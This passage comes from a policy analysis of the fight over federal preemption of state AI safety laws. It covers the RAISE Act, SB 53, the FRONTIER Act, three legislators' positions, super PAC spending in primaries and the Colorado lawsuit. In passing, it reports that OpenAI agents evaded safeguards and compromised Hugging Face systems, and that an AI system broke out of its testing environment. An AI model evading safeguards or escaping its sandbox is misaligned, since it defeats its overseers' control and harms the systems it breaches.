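Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Senate, objected to the moratorium on May 12, 2025, ten days before the House passed it. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) wrote that no one can declare AI safe and then leave it "unmonitored for a decade", and called the proposal "a 10-year regulatory vacuum". They objected to the ban's length and the lack of regulation while it lasted, so a shorter ban with federal safety rules would have answered much of their complaint.

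When Trump signed the executive order that December, Wiener defended the states' powers, but Bores talked mostly about Congress. In Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, Bores said that Trump was "throwing the door wide open" to out-of-control AI development and that Congress needed to set guardrails before it was too late.

By then Bores was himself running for a Manhattan seat in Congress, and in February 2026 he published a plan for federal AI policy. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* lists independent safety testing of powerful models, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and work with allies on standards to prevent an arms race. The plan also covers children's safety, privacy, data centers and a tax on large AI companies to pay for an "AI dividend". The proposals Axios lists include no position on state law and could set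 either a floor or a ceiling. A federal testing requirement, for example, could leave New York free to demand more, or it could replace the RAISE Act.

Bores made his position clearer on June 16, when he signed the joint letter opposing the June 2026 draft, even though the draft offered federal duties in return. His signature does not establish what he thinks of the narrower FRONTIER Act.

### Leading the Future and the New York primary

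A week after the letter, Bores lost the Democratic primary. He had been the first target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that Leading the Future planned to spend over $100 million on the midterms and wanted "a clear, consistent national framework". The Public First network pledged $50 million for candidates of both parties who support regulation.

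One $1 million ad accused Bores of hypocrisy for demanding AI safeguards after working at Palantir, a charge that had little to do with preemption. Bores has said he left the company over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He told NOTUS that the donors were treating the spending as a venture capital investment, because unrestricted control of AI could be worth trillions to them.

The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Voters were therefore not choosing between state regulation and federal preemption, so the result is not evidence that they rejected Bores's law.

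The result is also poor evidence of how the money affected the race. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks helped Bores. He says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin may be right, but Encode is an ally that helped organize the June 2025 letter, and a little-known candidate can rise in the polls for many reasons. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

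The campaign may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere. A legislator who decided against writing a frontier bill after watching the race would have no reason to announce it, so even a large effect would be hard to detect.

Since his defeat, Bores has continued to work with the other authors, joining Wiener and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech in calling on the leading AI companies to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models until safety research catches up. The California State Senate says the call followed reports that OpenAI agents had evaded safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Third parties would verify the agreement, which the legislators said would not replace state, federal or international action. SB 53, which requires published safety plans and incident reports, was already in force, so the legislators evidently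 did not think those measures were enough.

### Doug Fiefia

Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have brought much of California's approach to Utah. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it used the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, and whistleblowers could have sued.

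On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it.

The White House called Utah's HB 286 unfixable even though part of it was a child-safety law, and Trump had promised in his executive order that the federal statute he wanted would not preempt state child-safety laws. The administration could have asked Utah to keep that part and drop the rest. Its rejection of the whole bill gave state legislators reason to doubt that the exception would help a bill that covers both children and frontier models.

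On June 23, the day Bores lost, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He had criticized the AI industry's political spending during the campaign, according to Axios. Many issues can decide a local primary, but this one shows that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI and still win easily. Fiefia is now a senator-elect and plans to bring his bill back in the coming session.

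Keith reports that at a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, Fiefia said the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He said states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He also criticized a three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI" and states might need to respond to new risks.

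Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, does not fit this division very well, because a safety plan for frontier models deals largely with risks that cross state lines. The bill is consistent with the division if it is a stopgap that Utah would no longer need once Congress acted. But if Fiefia wants Utah to keep such a law afterwards, he is asking for a federal floor, and the states and the federal government would share responsibility for catastrophic risk.

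Broadband Breakfast observes that Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar the core of Fiefia's HB 286, while the savings clause would keep state rules that protect minors. The outlet adds that, according to a November 19 summary from Trahan's office, the bill would preserve state laws that offer more protection. Section 9 as introduced has no general exception of that kind, so Utah could not safely rely on the summary. Fiefia's objection about time applies more strongly to this bill than to the June draft because Section 9 never expires.

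He also answers the patchwork complaint by calling for states to coordinate. He and Representative Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a network of younger legislators. States can reduce differences by copying one another, as HB 286 does with its thresholds, although nothing obliges the next state to copy them.

### How the three positions differ

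| Legislator | Wants from Congress | Position on state law | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | A strong regulator, safety standards, audits, a block on self-improving AI and a cap on training compute | States should be free to go beyond a national standard; opposes "broad" preemption | Whether he would trade some state power for a much stronger federal law |
| Bores | Independent testing, cybersecurity incident reports and international standards | Opposed the moratorium and the June 2026 draft | Whether federal testing should replace state frontier laws or add to them |
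| Fiefia | Action on catastrophic risks that cross state lines | States should keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud; opposes broad preemption | Whether states should keep frontier laws after Congress acts |

Fiefia's position seems the easiest of the three to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's preemption clause covers roughly the subject he would leave to the federal government. Wiener's would be the hardest, because he wants far more federal regulation than the bill contains and has said that even his own law should not be the last word. Bores's position is difficult to place. He has asked for federal rules more often than he has defended state ones, yet he rejected the June draft, which included some federal rules.

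The two Democrats and the Republican also disagree about the role Congress should play. Wiener wants a powerful new federal regulator, with courts able to stop a company's work, while Fiefia said at the December panel that Utah was looking for a way to require audits without expanding government. If Congress paired such a regulator with preemption of state frontier laws, Fiefia might object more to the regulator than to the preemption.

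## The case for one national rule, and the points on which the sides part

Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and supporters of preemption start from a similar idea. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan write that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", so protection should not depend on a person's zip code. They credit California, New York and Illinois with "serious work", but want a single standard that would cover every American and spare developers "dozens of different legal regimes". They also argue that the rules will outlast changes of government only if both parties write them.

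Business groups had asked for a national rule earlier. A coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the moratorium in a June 2025 letter. A coalition letter of January 2026 asked for temporary, targeted preemption, close to what Obernolte and Trahan proposed five months later. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has argued for a harmonized standard. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law must preempt state laws because experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

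Congress has preempted state law in other national industries. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, gives aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety as examples in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. These examples support preemption in general, but they involve much heavier federal regulation than any of the AI bills propose. Federal regulators must approve a new drug or airliner before a company can sell it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without anyone's approval.

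The argument about zip codes doesn't require preemption either. A federal floor would protect people in all fifty states just as well, and California could still go further. Supporters need some other reason to bar stricter state laws, such as the cost of following many rules or the need to win votes. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, conceded that it was "not perfect" but said the country needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If Republicans will accept federal duties only in exchange for preemption, a legislator who rejects the exchange may get neither.

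The joint letters should have answered that argument more directly, though the claim about Republican votes is hard to test because Congress has passed no version of the exchange.

### What each proposal would override

State legislators complain that Congress would override much more state law than it needs to. Three laws show how far this is true: California's SB 53, a law that lets people sue anyone who uses AI to make a fake sexual image of them, and a ban on housing discrimination that does not mention AI.

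| Law | Moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Blocked for ten years | Mostly blocked for three years | Main duties blocked, with no end date |
| Lawsuits over AI-made sexual images | Probably blocked for ten years | Survives | Survives |
| General ban on housing discrimination | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The moratorium would have put the law on sexual images at risk because the law singles out AI and is not a criminal law. A state could have kept the law by extending it to every faked image, however it was made. The June draft would leave the law in place because the law regulates what people do with a model.

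The result under the June draft changes if the state instead orders developers to train their models to refuse requests for such images. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment, and a rule that changes how a company trains or tests a model before release could count as either. American Action Forum also questions where the draft would draw the line between the two. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem here because its preemption clause covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

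Housing shows why a savings clause for general laws may not satisfy the legislators. A general anti-discrimination law bars a landlord from rejecting tenants because of their race, with or without software. It does not require the software's developer to test for bias or disclose the results, and a rejected tenant may have no way of knowing what the software did. Colorado's 2024 AI law tried to fill that gap by placing duties on both developers and the businesses using their systems. The June draft would probably have preempted at least some of the developers' duties and left the businesses' duties in place.

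So the complaint about breadth is right about the moratorium, partly right about the June draft, and mostly wrong about the FRONTIER Act, which would leave nearly all state AI law alone.

### How different the state laws are

Supporters of preemption often measure the patchwork by counting bills, though most bills fail and companies have to comply only with those that become law. In March 2026, the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, cited 726 bills that were pending or awaiting a governor's signature. Another count that year exceeded 1,500, but states had enacted only a little over 100 AI laws of the kinds at issue.

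The foundation's examples also cover very different subjects. An Illinois bill would make developers report safety incidents and publish their safety protocols, and a New Jersey bill would require safety tests. A Hawaii bill would require businesses to manage the risk of discrimination when they use AI, and a Minnesota bill would ban using certain consumer data to set prices. The moratorium would have blocked all four. The FRONTIER Act would block much of the Illinois bill and perhaps part of New Jersey's, but companies would still have to follow the Hawaii and Minnesota rules if they became law.

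States have also become more cautious. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors vetoed or derailed several wide-ranging measures, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, and that legislators then introduced more targeted bills. Governors have therefore blocked some of the strictest rules without help from Congress.

Only three of the enacted laws are frontier laws, and they are quite similar. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington policy institute, sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in it. The three laws do differ in some details:

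| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership and business filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| State duties that a federal rule could satisfy | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, safety frameworks and audits |

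A company can obey all of these rules by reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing the extra forms. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows its own policies (Fortune, 2026), so the audit doesn't force the company to adopt a safety plan that California would reject. The present burden is duplicated paperwork for a few very large companies, which is a weak reason to displace three state laws.

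The last row of the table shows a way to reduce even that cost. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that New York and California can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and Illinois can also accept one for safety frameworks and audits. The law firm adds that these clauses make a court less likely to find the state laws preempted by implication.

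States could also exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. This would help states without a frontier law and might persuade some that they don't need one.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Suppose one state banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature first tried to do, and another state's regulator disagreed about which models qualified. A developer can change a chatbot's settings for users in Utah, but it can't train a different model for each state. The strictest state could then in effect set the rule for the whole country, including people who did not elect its legislators. This has not happened, because New York dropped its ban before the law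 took effect, but supporters of preemption can reasonably argue that Congress should act before it does.

Laws on children's use of chatbots could create sharper conflicts sooner. One state might require a company to check users' ages while another limits the personal data it can collect to do so. Yet the FRONTIER Act preserves laws protecting minors, and the June draft preserves laws on how companies offer chatbots to the public. One of the draft's sponsors praised it for "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Both proposals would therefore leave in place some of the rules most likely to conflict, while the FRONTIER Act would replace three state laws that already agree on most points.

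### Whether the federal rule is strong enough

A federal law that bars states from going further does less harm if its own requirements are strict. The FRONTIER Act would in several ways require more than the state laws it displaces. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in November 2025, criticized California's law mainly for having no outside verification and no minimum standard for a company's safety plan. According to the paper, a developer could write that it did almost nothing about a risk because it thought the risk unimportant, or abandon a promise by publishing a new policy.

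The FRONTIER Act addresses both complaints. Large developers would need yearly audits, and their safety frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new under secretary of commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the secretary of commerce could also suspend work on a model for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. A violation could cost $10 million a day. None of the three state laws relies on a power like this.

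The federal duties in the FRONTIER Act have gaps. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has trained a frontier model must publish a safety framework in California. Under the Act, the same company would not have to publish one unless it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and Section 9 would probably stop California from requiring one. The bill also lacks the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. State whistleblower laws may survive because Section 9 does not mention them, but a developer could argue that a required channel for reporting catastrophic risks is a disclosure rule.

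Verification organizations would ask whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with enormous expected economic benefits could therefore pass with a level of risk that many state legislators would reject, and the people exposed to that risk might not be the ones who benefit.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of frontier models burdens relatively harmless systems. A definition can also be too narrow, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how rules can miss smaller models that become dangerous through more efficient training. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, if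 developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them, because Section 9 would stop the states from covering them in their own laws.

A ceiling also makes the whole country's rules depend on one administration. An under secretary who disliked regulation could write very weak minimum requirements, which state attorneys general could enforce but not add to. Under a floor, a state could respond to weak federal rules by tightening its own.

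The June draft's three-year limit would reduce these dangers, but three years is a long time in this field. Three years before December 2026, Wiener had not yet introduced SB 1047. The first state bill on frontier models, the veto, the three enacted laws and the first audit requirement all came within the next three years. AI has changed at least as much. In late 2023, the best-known systems were chatbots. By July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

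The draft would also have given developers up to a year to arrange their first independent audit, so a third of the preemption period could have passed before anyone outside a company checked its safety plan. Three years might still seem short to a company planning a large investment, since state rules could return before it finished its next generation of models. Congress could address both concerns by preempting state law only while the required audits and federal enforcement were actually taking place.

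### Whether the executive branch can act alone

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state laws in court without waiting for Congress. Its first target was Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), the law required developers of systems used in decisions about education, jobs, finance, health care and housing to make disclosures and reduce risks. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

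On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the law, arguing among other things that an AI model is protected expression. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24. It objected that the law would force models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias", and criticized an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The law firm Proskauer described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's executive order.

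The department claimed that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause by both requiring and permitting discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It did not rely on the order to override the law. This supports Titone's view that the president cannot displace a state law by order, because the department needed a constitutional argument, which it could have made without an order.

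On April 27, a federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law while the case continued. The order did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law, so the administration got much of what it wanted without having to prove its claim.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the executive order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order and xAI's lawsuit may have helped in Colorado, but the law was already in trouble. Thierer's testimony notes that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had asked Congress to preempt laws like it, and that legislators had voted to delay it, both before xAI sued. In Utah, the White House used a letter to defeat Fiefia's bill. Texas is a doubtful example because its legislature had no regular session in 2026.

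The order has not stopped the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, reports that the administration defended its legislative framework by warning of "woke" state laws, and gives Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act as examples. The label fits the RAISE Act poorly because that law concerns catastrophic harm. The equal protection claim against Colorado would also be hard to make against the RAISE Act or SB 53, because neither sets rules for how developers treat people of different races or sexes.

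xAI's argument about expression might transfer more easily, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act make companies publish statements about safety. A company could object that the state is compelling it to speak. Courts often let governments require factual disclosures from businesses, however, and a judge might see a safety framework as one of these. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, expect that the department's intervention could encourage private companies to challenge other state laws. Jenner & Block (2026), their law firm, noted that the Commerce Department had not yet published its review of state AI laws, which left the government's next targets unclear.

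Even successful lawsuits would give supporters of preemption only half of what they want, because courts can strike down state laws but cannot write a federal safety standard to replace them. The executive branch has little power under existing law to set one, and the order on frontier models that Trump signed in early June 2026 makes it voluntary for developers to submit their models for a 30-day review. Obernolte and Trahan still need Congress to make such duties binding nationwide.
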